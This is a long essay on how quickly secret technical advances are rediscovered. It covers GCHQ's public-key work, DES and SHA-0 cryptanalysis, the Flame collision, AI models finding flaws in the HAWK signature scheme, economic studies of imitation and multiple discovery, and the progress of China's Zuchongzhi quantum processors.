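GCHQ got very little out of being first. Cocks told *Chalkdust* that the agency had seriously considered using his method and had rightly decided that it needed too much computation for the computers of the time. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, thought instead that GCHQ had the mathematics but missed its significance. Campbell (1999), in *Going to war over prime numbers*, takes a similar view and blames secrecy. He quotes Williamson's internal admission that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" and needed help from someone who knew more number theory. An academic could have asked the best specialists in the world. Once the research was public, an American designer of arms control equipment read about digital signatures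 in *Scientific American* and started work at once. By 1986, monitoring boxes around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan were using RSA.

Word of the British work spread slowly. In the early 1980s Diffie heard that a director of the NSA had claimed the invention for his agency, which nobody has substantiated. In September 1982 Diffie went to see Ellis, who would say little more than "you people did much more with it than we did". GCHQ considered publishing in 1984 but dropped the plan during the row over *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a retired intelligence officer. It published in December 1997, a few days after Ellis died.

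The early dates depend on GCHQ's papers, which the agency at first posted only as retyped text. Campbell reports that Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, called this "thoroughly unsatisfactory", since nobody could check whether GCHQ had altered them. According to The Aperiodical, GCHQ later released two of Ellis's papers from 1970. Baker (2016) announced the release to a cryptography mailing list that March, in *UK GCHQ finally declassifies Ellis papers on public key crypto*. Diffie had accepted the British claim long before.

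### Differential cryptanalysis and the design of DES

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt its cash machine traffic. The resulting cipher became an American standard in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. IBM published the whole algorithm, but not the reasons for its design. Many people suspected that the designers had hidden a weakness in it for the NSA, which had advised them.

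DES encrypts 64 bits at a time in sixteen rounds, using a 56-bit key. Each round combines part of the message with part of the key using XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The result goes through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, which each turn six bits into four.

Differential cryptanalysis tracks the difference between two messages as they are encrypted. For example, 1011 and 1001 differ only in the third bit. After XOR with the key 0110 they become 1101 and 1111, which still differ only in the third bit, and the same is true for any other key. An attacker can therefore follow the difference without knowing the key, until it reaches an S-box. The S-boxes make the difference harder to predict, but not completely unpredictable. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, gives the example of a six-bit difference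 shared by 32 pairs of inputs. Eight of those pairs produce the same output difference, whereas an even spread over the sixteen possible output differences would give two pairs for each.

The attacker links likely differences into a path through the rounds, gets the target's machine to encrypt a vast number of message pairs, and looks for a pair whose outputs differ as predicted. That pair probably followed the path, which reveals something about the key.

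Don Coppersmith, who had been on the IBM team, disclosed in 1994 that it had known of this attack by 1974, under the name "T attack", and had designed DES to resist it. One rule allowed no more than eight of the 32 pairs that share an input difference to produce the same output difference. Every S-box on the path therefore multiplies the chance of a correct prediction by a quarter or less. Other rules made differences spread, so a path had to cross at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average. An attacker who has to predict twelve rounds faces about nineteen S-boxes, and the chance of getting them all right is at most about one in 270 billion. The best differential attack on the full cipher is harder still and needs about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

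IBM kept the technique secret after discussions with the NSA. Coppersmith explains that it works against many ciphers, and that publishing it would have weakened America's advantage over other countries. The journalist Steven Levy, as summarised by the digital library SolarSPELL, writes that the NSA asked IBM to keep it secret.

Outsiders took sixteen years to rediscover differential cryptanalysis. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against FEAL, a Japanese cipher, and in 1990 Sean Murphy published the method in an attack on a newer version of FEAL. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who had been working on it since 1988, followed soon after. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, they broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. The hardening of DES may have helped keep the secret, because outsiders studied DES more than any other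 cipher and, unlike FEAL, which had not been hardened, it gave them little sign that the attack existed.

After 1990, anyone who knew about differential cryptanalysis could see that DES resisted it far better than a cipher with random S-boxes would. This strongly suggested that the designers of DES had known about the attack, and Coppersmith confirmed in 1994 that they had.

### The correction to SHA-0

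A hash function condenses a file of any length into a short digest. People who sign a file digitally usually sign its digest, so if two files have the same digest (a collision), a signature on one is also valid for the other. In May 1993 the US government adopted an NSA-designed hash function now known as SHA-0. Its digests are 160 bits long, so finding a collision by trying files at random would take about 2⁸⁰ files.

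NIST announced in April 1994 that NSA researchers had discovered a "minor flaw" in SHA-0 and that it would correct the standard, but it did not describe the flaw. The corrected version, SHA-1, came out in April 1995 and differs from SHA-0 only in an added step that rotates certain 32-bit words by one bit.

In 1998, Chabaud and Joux's *Differential Collisions in SHA-0* showed what the rotation achieved. SHA-0 stretches sixteen 32-bit words of the message into eighty, treating each of the 32 bit positions separately, so they could study one position by itself. A single position has only 65,536 possible patterns. They checked them all and built an attack that finds a collision in about 2⁶¹ steps, half a million times fewer than the 2⁸⁰ needed for random search. The rotation added in SHA-1 mixes the bit positions, so the attack no longer beats random search. They concluded that SHA-1 "seems to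 be designed to counter this kind of attack".

The fit between attack and correction is good circumstantial evidence that the NSA had found something similar, but the agency has never published its reasons. The correction may also have sped up the rediscovery, since anyone could compare the two versions and ask what the rotation prevented. Two groups succeeded within about a year. Wang, Yu and Yin report in *Efficient Collision Search Attacks on SHA-0* that Xiaoyun Wang had found the same line of attack in 1997. Chabaud and Joux worked at a French armaments centre, so their rediscovery came from another government's defence researchers, though they published it.

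Joux announced the first SHA-0 collision in August 2004, after about 80,000 hours of processor time. Wang and her colleagues then developed techniques that also worked against SHA-1, the NSA's replacement for SHA-0. The agency either had not found that weakness by 1995 or had chosen not to disclose it.

### The collision in Flame

Flame was spyware that security companies and Iran's computer emergency team discovered in May 2012, mostly on computers in the Middle East. It spread by posing as a Microsoft Windows update, which required a certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft. Its makers obtained one using a collision in MD5, an older hash function. They prepared a harmless certificate and a malicious one with the same digest. An overlooked Microsoft licensing service that still used MD5 signed the harmless certificate, and they copied the signature onto the malicious one.

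Marc Stevens, a researcher at the Dutch institute CWI, had helped invent this kind of collision in 2007 and released software for it in June 2009. Only one of the two certificates was in circulation, but he had written a program that could reconstruct the colliding part of the missing one. He found that Flame's makers had used a variant that nobody had published, rather than his method as he had expected. He said at the time that its design had required "world-class cryptanalysis". The makers appear to have carried out the attack in February 2010, and Stevens thought they might well have begun developing it before his software came out.

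Fillinger and Stevens reached a less flattering conclusion in a fuller reconstruction, *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*. They estimated that the attack took about 40,000 processor-core hours, roughly 27 times as much work as the published method. They saw the work of real experts but "no indications at all of superior techniques". They also doubted that the makers had held back a better method to keep it secret, because nobody knew at the time that a single certificate could reveal so much.

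No government has admitted to making Flame. Fillinger and Stevens cite a *Washington Post* report in which unnamed officials called it a joint American and Israeli operation. If the report is right, two of the most capable codebreaking states were using a secret method that was less efficient than the public one, though they may have had better methods that they didn't use in Flame.

### Did the agencies' lead shrink?

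| Discovery | Found in secret | Found in the open | Time to rediscovery | Secret work became public | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of Enigma by Britain | 1940 | no comparable event | – | 1974 | 34 years |
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | December 1997 | 28 years |
| RSA-type encryption | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months | December 1997 | 24 years |
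| Public key exchange | between early 1974 and August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months to almost 3 years | December 1997 | 21 to 24 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | 16 years or more | 1994 | 20 years or more |
| Flaw in SHA-0 | by April 1994 | 1997 and 1998 | 3 to 4 years | existence in 1994, details never | over 32 years for the details |
| MD5 collision used in Flame | by February 2010 | similar attack in 2007 | no lead shown | June 2012 | 2 years 4 months |

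The time it took to rediscover secret attacks on ciphers and hash functions fell from sixteen years to three or four, and then to nothing. Public research in cryptography grew enormously over the same period. In the early 1970s hardly anyone outside governments and a few companies studied ciphers. By the late 1990s two groups could independently find the same flaw in a hash function. The NSA's position in computing also weakened. Burke's *It Wasn't All Magic*, an NSA history, opens with a retired officer's recollection that the agency and its predecessors drove the computer industry in its early days, kept pace in the 1960s and started losing ground in the 1970s.

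One reason to distrust the trend is that GCHQ's leads in public-key cryptography were already short in the 1970s, when the open field was tiny. Businesses and universities could see the key distribution problem for themselves, which probably mattered more than how many people were working on it.

The table also leaves out every discovery that is still secret. A discovery from 1974 has had more than fifty years to become public, but one from 2010 has had sixteen. If an agency found an attack in 2015 that will take outsiders twenty years to match, it would not appear in the table until 2035. Any breakthrough in the NSA's own quantum research could be missing for the same reason. Recent cases would therefore show short leads even if the typical lead had not changed. The growth of open research is better evidence that leads have shrunk than the intervals in the table, but neither can rule out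 an unusually long lead.

The delay between the rediscovery of a secret and its disclosure varies. GCHQ waited about twenty years after outsiders had published everything important, and the NSA has still not explained SHA-0. In Flame's case, the public learned quickly because the attackers had to leave the forged certificate on their victims' computers.

### When a search for attacks costs $100,000

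In 2026 AI models began to find attacks that specialists had missed. HAWK, a candidate for a new American standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

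HAWK relies on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker has to work out how a disguised grid corresponds to a known one. Mathematicians had already proved that an attack would be possible given a certain kind of symmetry, a way of moving the grid so that it lands exactly on itself. They did not know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's grid. Several copies of the model worked on the problem together, and one of them made the key idea work after another had dismissed it as infeasible. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions still can't be broken in practice, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers had intended.

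The flaw Claude Mythos found in HAWK stayed secret for only weeks, because Anthropic told the scheme's designers in June. It endangered no one, because nobody had put HAWK into use. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the designers withdrew the scheme. The person running the experiment knew theoretical computer science but was not a specialist in lattices, and mostly helped with project management. Other models can also break cryptographic schemes. In a test of 191 codebreaking tasks, released the same month, five models each broke between six and twelve full-strength schemes (The Hacker News, 2026).

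Nobody has yet measured how this affects the time before rediscovery, so the effect has to be inferred. Suppose ten groups can look for a particular flaw, and each has a 5% chance per year of finding it. The first success then comes after about two years on average. If cheap models let two hundred groups look, each with the same chance, the average falls to about five weeks. On this reasoning, a secret like the one IBM and the NSA kept for sixteen years would be much harder to keep today. The separate discoveries that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 also suggest this, although outsiders do not know how much time passed between them.

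The calculation assumes that the groups search independently. If they all use the same few models, they may all miss the same flaw. A developer with a stronger, unreleased model could find flaws that nobody else's model can, and might keep them secret for about as long as its model stays ahead. It could also run hundreds of searches at once. Each secret might then last less time than in the past, but one organisation might hold more of them at once.

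Checking results also takes time. In the same project, the model spent about a week finding a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. Two researchers who do not specialise in cryptography then needed almost a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct. They could not test it by running it, because it requires far more data than anyone could collect. An organisation with many expert cryptographers would have an advantage in checking such results. The HAWK attack was easier to check, because the model could run it from start to finish and see whether it recovered the key. If practical attacks are generally easier to check, rivals will rediscover them sooner than theoretical ones.

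## How quickly rivals learn and catch up: studies across many technologies

The Soviet Union matched the American atomic bomb in four years, while outsiders took sixteen to rediscover IBM's secret attack on ciphers. Single cases like these can be used to argue either that secrets are short-lived or that they last. Economists and sociologists have tried to avoid this problem by collecting many cases, mostly from ordinary industry and science, where people guard secrets less closely than in these two cases.

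### What companies find out about each other

In a survey published in 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield collected estimates from 100 American firms of how quickly rivals learned about major new products and processes. Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop one within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how it worked within about a year.

Firms don't notice every leak, so rivals may have known even sooner than the firms believed. But these were commercial projects, whose suppliers and customers had no particular reason to keep quiet, whereas a government can threaten engineers with prison for talking.

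Some of the leaks are deliberate. In *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), Eric von Hippel describes interviews with managers at eleven American companies that make steel, mostly from scrap. At ten of them, engineers routinely traded unpublished know-how with counterparts at other firms, sometimes direct competitors. Whoever got help owed a favour in return. But the engineers refused to share anything they judged vital to their own firm, so this trade probably spreads the most valuable secrets last. For several years, one company kept secret a way of rolling an unusual shape that earned it an extra $140 a ton, when ordinary wire rod cost about $284 a ton to make. It apparently lost the secret when its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade meeting.

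A rival that knows how a product works may still need years to make one. In 1981 Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published a study of 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. According to Mansfield's summary in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, imitators needed on average about 70% of the innovator's time and 65% of its money. The imitator's time was measured from the start of its own research to the day its product went on sale. For about half the products, the imitator took either less than 40% of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator. For one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had specialised experience that its patents did not reveal.

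Patents gave limited protection, and rivals imitated 60% of the patented successes within four years. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation quicker and cheaper, because the firm would have had to disclose some of the essential information it was successfully keeping secret.

Together, the two studies suggest roughly how long a commercial lead might last. Suppose a product takes five years to develop. A rival that starts when the product goes on sale, and needs 70% of the time, arrives three and a half years later. A rival that hears of the project after eighteen months and starts at once has nothing to copy yet, so it might need the full five years and arrive eighteen months behind the leader. If it also steals the designs, and so needs only three and a half years, it arrives at the same time as the leader. Hiding a project's existence can therefore protect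 a lead as much as hiding its contents.

Even ideas that nobody hides take years to spread. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, measured how long American firms took to cite each other's work. The most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. The lag includes the time the citing firms took to do and publish their own work, so they will have known of the ideas earlier.

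### Simultaneous discovery

A rival can also catch up without learning anything from the leader. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. They argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its ingredients exist. In one of their examples, quoted by Kelly (2010), somebody was bound to build an electric railway once railways and electric motors existed, and at least six men claimed to have done so independently. Alexander Graham Bell beat Elisha Gray to the patent office with the telephone by only a few hours, according to Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*.

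According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, the sociologist Robert Merton believed that people normally make the same discovery independently, and that when only one person makes it, others usually would have done so had they not heard the news first. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber examined 264 cases of multiple discovery. In about a fifth of them the discoveries came within a year of each other, but in about a third they were ten years or more apart.

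Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, also cautioned that historians know who made a discovery but rarely know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. If few people are working on a problem, he wrote, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while. This matters for fields with only a few frontier groups.

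Critics have objected that many of the listed discoveries were not really the same. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) defines the term as two or more people independently arriving at a "similar" theory or invention, which is a loose standard. The historian Thomas Kuhn studied a dozen men who supposedly discovered the conservation of energy in the early nineteenth century, and found that they seldom said the same thing. A historian of ideas may also want to count the integrated circuit as two inventions. Jack Kilby's first chip, of 1958, joined its components with fine wires attached by hand, while Robert Noyce's design of 1959 used metal lines on the surface of the chip, which suited mass production.

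For a hidden lead, the looser definition is usually the right one, because a rival does not need the leader's algorithm if it has another that breaks the same cipher. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, similarly count papers as multiple discoveries if they independently displace the same earlier paper in later citations. They found that the number of papers per discovery follows a power law, with most cases involving only a few papers and a small number involving far more than chance would produce if the discoveries were independent. However, *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) points out that a single missing citation can move the index behind this method from one end of its scale to the other. The index can also miss simultaneous discoveries if one of the papers cites the other.

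### How often anyone finds the same thing

A list of multiple discoveries cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person found. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that look at whole fields. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. If the average project was half finished, this implies a risk of about 2.5% per project. Structural biologists deposit nearly all their protein structures in a shared databank, usually before publication, which makes duplicated work easy to see. Between 1999 and 2017, independent teams worked on the same or closely related proteins in 2.9% of cases.

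At these rates, an idea can stay undiscovered for a long time. If a researcher drops an idea and the chance that someone else publishes it is 2 to 3% a year, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is 54 to 67%. But researchers crowd around problems that look important. The most popular group of proteins in the databank had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If the chance of someone else publishing the idea is 10% a year instead, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years drops to 12%.

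Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. A trick that unexpectedly makes a codebreaking quantum computer ten times easier to build would be an example. Many groups are working towards the computer itself, because everybody in the field can see that it would be important.

Isolation makes rediscovery less likely still. During the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and judging by paper titles, the two sides' research topics grew less alike each year. Mathematics split in a similar way during the Cold War. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis said that one problem had stumped him for twenty years and nobody he asked in America could help, but when he asked a Soviet colleague, he learned that Soviet mathematicians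 had done a lot of work on such problems.

### A simple model of rediscovery

Suppose that N rivals each have a rate r per year of matching a secret result. In a short time Δt, each of them fails with probability 1 − rΔt. Multiplying these probabilities together for all the rivals, and for all the short intervals up to time t, gives

chance that nobody has matched the result = exp(−Nrt)

The average wait for the first match is 1/(Nr) years. With r = 0.1:

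| Rivals | Nobody after 3 years | Nobody after 10 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 14% | 5 years |
| 5 | 22% | 0.7% | 2 years |
| 10 | 5% | less than 0.01% | 1 year |

The formula estimates the time until a rival catches up, not the time until anyone learns of the secret. It also underestimates the chance of a long lead, because rivals share blind spots. If there is a 30% chance that all ten rivals have dismissed the approach that works, the chance that nobody has matched it after three years is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 34%, instead of the formula's 5%. Adding more rivals with the same blind spots cannot bring that chance below 30%.

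Not knowing the rate has a similar effect. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, depending on how hard the problem is. The average is still 0.1, but the chance that ten rivals all fail for three years is about 37%. Most of that chance comes from the case where the problem is hard for everyone.

The rate at which rivals succeed can also rise, as it did for the atomic bomb once everyone knew that one worked. Suppose two rivals each have a rate of 0.1 a year for two years, then learn that the leader has succeeded, which raises their rates to 0.5 for the third year. The chance that neither has matched the result by the end of that year is 25%, compared with 55% if their rates had stayed at 0.1. This gives the leader a reason to hide even the fact that it has succeeded.

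Finally, a constant rate implies that a rival might succeed tomorrow, which is reasonable for an idea but not for a large machine. If a machine takes at least four years to build, a rival that starts from nothing cannot succeed sooner. With ten such rivals, the chance that none has succeeded falls to 5% after seven years instead of three. Rivals that started before the leader finished will need less time, so the number of programmes already under way matters.

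### Races between states

The philosopher Nick Bostrom collected figures for large machines in *Superintelligence* (2014). A table in its fifth chapter gives the years in which different countries first achieved several strategically important technologies. These are some of the intervals between the United States and the Soviet Union:

| Capability | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
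| Thermonuclear bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 3 weeks |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years |

Bostrom concluded that the leader in such races is typically a few months to a few years ahead. To judge whether one AI project could get so far ahead that nobody could catch it, he compared this lead with the time AI might take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition takes hours, days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish it before the next one starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably be going through it at the same time. If it takes months or a few years, either could happen. Researchers can now measure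 the lags between AI developers directly.

The table is a small sample, and some of its lags, like the nine months for the thermonuclear bomb, are between different kinds of events. The three weeks for human spaceflight separate Yuri Gagarin's orbit from a fifteen-minute American flight that did not reach orbit. Both countries had also been working on most of these technologies for years, so a short lag does not mean the second country could have built the technology from scratch in that time. A country that had not already been working on a technology could take decades. China, the third country to put a person in orbit, did so in 2003, 42 years after the first.

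The choice of technologies matters more when the question is secrecy. A bomb test leaves fallout, a satellite passes over other countries, and the Soviet Union wanted the whole world to hear about Gagarin. The table therefore contains good evidence about how long leads last, but almost none about how long a country could hide one.

### What written instructions leave out

The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to copy the TEA laser, which sends an electric discharge across a tube of gas at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had invented it in the late 1960s and kept it secret until 1970. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins reported that nobody he spoke to had built one from published articles alone. The teams that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had a working laser, and advice from people who only knew about it was not enough. For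 example, the wires to the electrodes had to be short, but a circuit diagram does not show wire length, and some people with working lasers had not realised that it mattered.

Collins later described a more extreme case. Around 1980 a Moscow group published measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating after someone sets it ringing. No Western laboratory could match them until 1999, when physicists in Glasgow succeeded after the two groups had spent time in each other's laboratories. The Moscow group had a lead of almost twenty years without trying to hide its work.

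Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 paper. Designers at American weapons laboratories told them in interviews that computer models could not fully predict how a weapon would behave, and that they relied on judgement learned from older colleagues and from test results. MacKenzie and Spinardi also noted that later nuclear programmes generally took longer than the American one, although their scientists knew that a bomb was possible and had much more to read. Britain needed almost six years, from January 1947 to October 1952, even though several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if everyone stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons for long enough, the skill could die out, and a country that wanted the bomb would partly have to reinvent it.

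Other things besides lack of skill slowed these programmes. Britain in 1947 was also much poorer than the wartime United States. In the mid-1960s, an American weapons laboratory found that a few young physicists with no weapons experience could design a plausible plutonium bomb from public sources in less than three years, although they did not have to make plutonium or build and test their design.

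Tacit knowledge therefore protects a lead in building things better than a lead in ideas, at least until the people who have it change jobs. It gives less protection in AI, because a thief who copies a trained model can use it without learning its developers' skills, although improving the model would still require those skills.

### The secrets that are missing

All these studies, like any list of cryptographic discoveries, leave out secrets that people are still keeping. Merton's collection includes only discoveries that became public at least twice, and the firms Mansfield surveyed could report only the leaks they knew about.

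Statisticians can do much more about gaps in data when they know how many cases are missing. Of the 48 products in the 1981 study, 14 had no imitator yet, and Mansfield and his colleagues used the innovating firms' estimates for them. They could have recorded how long each of the 14 had gone without an imitator, and statisticians have good methods for data of that kind.

Suppose that laboratories make a hundred secret discoveries in one year, and that half become public after three years and half after forty. A historian who looks for them twenty years later will find only the fifty that stayed secret for three years, and nothing in those cases would suggest that another fifty exist. Studying a thousand discoveries instead of a hundred would make the historian more confident that secrets last three years, because the ones kept for forty would still be missing.

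A better study would start with a list of secrets compiled while they were still secret, and follow each one until it came out. Governments have such lists, but outsiders see little of them. For example, the US Patent Office has released figures showing that more than 5,000 patent applications are under secrecy orders, which forbid the inventors to publish. Outsiders cannot tell from these figures what the inventions are or whether anyone abroad has already made the same ones.

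## China's quantum computers in the published record

Outsiders can read a great deal about China's quantum computers. The physicist Pan Jianwei leads a large team at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei. Its processors are called Zuchongzhi, after a fifth-century mathematician. Like Google's processors, they use superconducting qubits, which are small electrical circuits on a chip that work only near absolute zero. The team publishes in American journals, and the American Physical Society's 2026 meeting listed an invited talk by team member Zha, titled *Recent Progress in Superconducting Quantum Computing at USTC*.

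### Records in random sampling

In October 2019 Google reported that its 53-qubit processor Sycamore had taken 200 seconds to complete a task that would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. The task, random circuit sampling, serves only as a test. The machine applies randomly chosen operations to its qubits, measures them, records the resulting string of zeros and ones, and starts again. Some strings should turn up more often than others, and an ordinary computer needs an enormous amount of arithmetic to work out which.

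USTC took the record in June 2021 with the 66-qubit Zuchongzhi 2. *Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* (2021) describes a run with 56 qubits and 20 cycles, or rounds of operations. According to the review *NISQ Computers* (2023), the run took about 1.2 hours, and the best supercomputer would have needed at least eight years. Google used 70 qubits in 2023. In December 2024, Gao, Fan and colleagues reported a run with 83 qubits and 32 cycles on the 105-qubit Zuchongzhi 3.0 in *Establishing a New Benchmark in Quantum Computational Advantage* (2024). They estimated that the American supercomputer Frontier would need 6.4 billion years for the same task, over a million times longer than for Google's hardest published run.

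Such estimates become outdated as algorithms for ordinary computers improve, so a sampling record can disappear without anyone building a better quantum computer. Gao and colleagues also recalculated the older experiments using newer algorithms. They estimated that on the Frontier supercomputer, Sycamore's 2019 run would now take 1.6 seconds, and the Zuchongzhi run once estimated at eight years would take 5.3 seconds.

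The 83-qubit result is also hard to check. Its fidelity was about 0.025%, which means roughly that one string in 4,000 carried the intended signal and the rest were noise. Nobody can calculate the correct answer for the whole circuit, so the team cut it into four patches small enough to simulate. The patches had a measured fidelity of 0.030%, close to the 0.033% that the team's error model predicted. The team used the same model to estimate the 0.025% figure for the whole circuit.

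Google had announced a sampling result for its own new 105-qubit processor, Willow, a week before the Chinese preprint. But Zhu Xiaobo, a leader of the USTC team, told Physics World that Google had published no peer-reviewed paper on the result, which made the two machines hard to compare.

Error rates are a steadier measure than sampling records. The figures for Zuchongzhi 2.0 come from the same review, and those for 3.0 come from Gao and colleagues. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for 3.2. Google published the figures for its own chips.

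| Processor | Figures from | Qubits | One-qubit error | Two-qubit error | Readout error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycamore (Google) | 2019 | 53 | 0.16% | 0.62% | 3.8% |
| Zuchongzhi 2.0 (USTC) | 2021 | 66 | 0.14% | 0.59% | 4.5% |
| Willow (Google) | 2024 | 105 | 0.035% | 0.33% | 0.77% |
| Zuchongzhi 3.0 (USTC) | 2024 | 105 | 0.10% | 0.38% | 0.82% |
| Zuchongzhi 3.2 (USTC) | 2026 | 107 | 0.10% | 0.51% | 1.1% |

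The rows are only roughly comparable. For example, Zuchongzhi 3.0 and 3.2 used different two-qubit operations, so the higher error in the last row doesn't necessarily mean the hardware got worse. By the end of 2024, USTC and Google had chips of the same size, and their qubits held their energy for about equally long (72 microseconds at USTC and 68 at Google), but Google could operate its qubits more accurately.

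By Zuchongzhi 3.1, an intermediate version, the Chinese chips had become good at using many qubits together. Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2025) entangled 95 of its 105 qubits in a single state, as they report in *One- and two-dimensional cluster states for topological phase simulation*. The same group had earlier entangled 51 on Zuchongzhi 2.0.

### What a suppression factor of 1.40 means

Sampling can work even when a run is almost all noise, but codebreaking cannot, so error correction is the better guide to the threat. The usual measure is the error suppression factor, Λ, which is the logical error rate at one code distance divided by the rate when the distance is increased by two. If Λ is above 1, the machine is below threshold, and larger codes lower the logical error rate.

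Google was the first to pass that point, with its Willow processor. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) reported a Λ of 2.14 and a distance-7 logical qubit made of 101 physical qubits, with an error rate of 0.143% per correction cycle. The logical qubit held its information 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit in it.

In December 2025, USTC reported a Λ of 1.40 for Zuchongzhi 3.2, also at distance 7. According to Quantum Computing Report, no other group outside the United States had got below the threshold. The table below shows how much the logical error rate falls as the code grows, if Λ stays constant.

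| Code distance | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Fall in error since distance 7, Λ = 2.14 | Fall in error since distance 7, Λ = 1.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 161 | 2.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 11 | 241 | 4.6 times | 2.0 times |
| 15 | 449 | 21 times | 3.8 times |
| 27 | 1,457 | 2,000 times | 29 times |

At distance 27, Willow's error rate would be below one in a million per cycle. A machine that started from the same 0.143% but had a Λ of 1.40 would need distance 51 and 5,201 physical qubits to reach that rate. Zuchongzhi 3.2 probably starts from a worse position. Lin and colleagues measured error rates of 1.3% to 2.0% per cycle for distance-3 codes on it, whereas Willow's figures imply about 0.65%. With a Λ of 1.40, going from distance 3 to distance 7 would reduce a rate of 1.5% to about 0.8%. Reaching one in a million would then take distance 61 and 7,441 physical qubits, about five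 times as many as Willow would need.

This difference could shrink quickly. Λ is roughly the threshold error rate divided by the physical error rate, so Willow's physical error rate is about 47% of the threshold and Zuchongzhi's is about 71%. If USTC cut its physical error rate by a third, it would roughly match Willow's Λ.

The extrapolation may also be too optimistic for both machines. When Google's team added errors on purpose, the logical error rate fell with an exponent about 80% as large as theory predicts. The team also ran a simpler code, which protects against only one kind of error at a time, up to distance 29. At the largest sizes, its error rate stopped falling at about one error in ten billion cycles, because about once an hour a burst of errors hit some 30 neighbouring qubits together. Google did not know what caused the bursts.

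USTC and Google use different methods to control an error called leakage. Superconducting qubits have more energy levels than the two that stand for 0 and 1, and a qubit that leaks into a higher level causes errors in its neighbours over many cycles. Google removes leakage with pulses that shift the qubits' frequencies, while USTC uses microwave pulses, the kind of signal that already controls the qubits. Ivezic, in *China’s Zuchongzhi 3.2 Crosses the Error Correction Threshold*, reports that USTC's method cut leakage by a factor of 72 after 40 cycles. Ivezic, who runs a consultancy that sells advice on quantum security, thinks the method could be easier to scale up because it needs fewer wires into the refrigerator. In Ling's *China’s new quantum computer hits stability milestone, beating Google on efficiency*, the physicist Joseph Emerson, who was not involved, calls the experiment "an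 impressive feat" but says it is far from the scale that practical uses need.

### How far behind was USTC?

USTC's lag behind Google depends on whether one compares preprint dates or journal dates. A preprint date shows when a result first became public, while a journal date also includes the time spent on review and editing. The table gives the lag both ways.

| Milestone | Google: first public, journal | USTC: first public, journal | Lag by first appearance | Lag by journal date |
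|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at or beyond Sycamore's 2019 level | Oct 2019, Oct 2019 | June 2021, Oct 2021 | 20 months | 24 months |
| Sampling at or beyond Google's 70-qubit level | Apr 2023, Oct 2024 | Dec 2024, Mar 2025 | 20 months | 5 months |
| A distance-5 code that beats distance-3 codes | July 2022, Feb 2023 | Dec 2025, Dec 2025 | 41 months | 34 months |
| A distance-7 code below threshold | Aug 2024, Dec 2024 | Dec 2025, Dec 2025 | 16 months | 12 months |

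The second row changes most. Google's paper took almost eighteen months to go from preprint to journal, and USTC's took eleven weeks. The USTC team had been able to read Google's preprint for twenty months when it posted its own, but journal dates alone would suggest that China caught up in five. For the distance-7 code, the sixteen-month lag is measured from Google's preprint to USTC's journal article, so it would be shorter if a draft of the Chinese paper circulated earlier.

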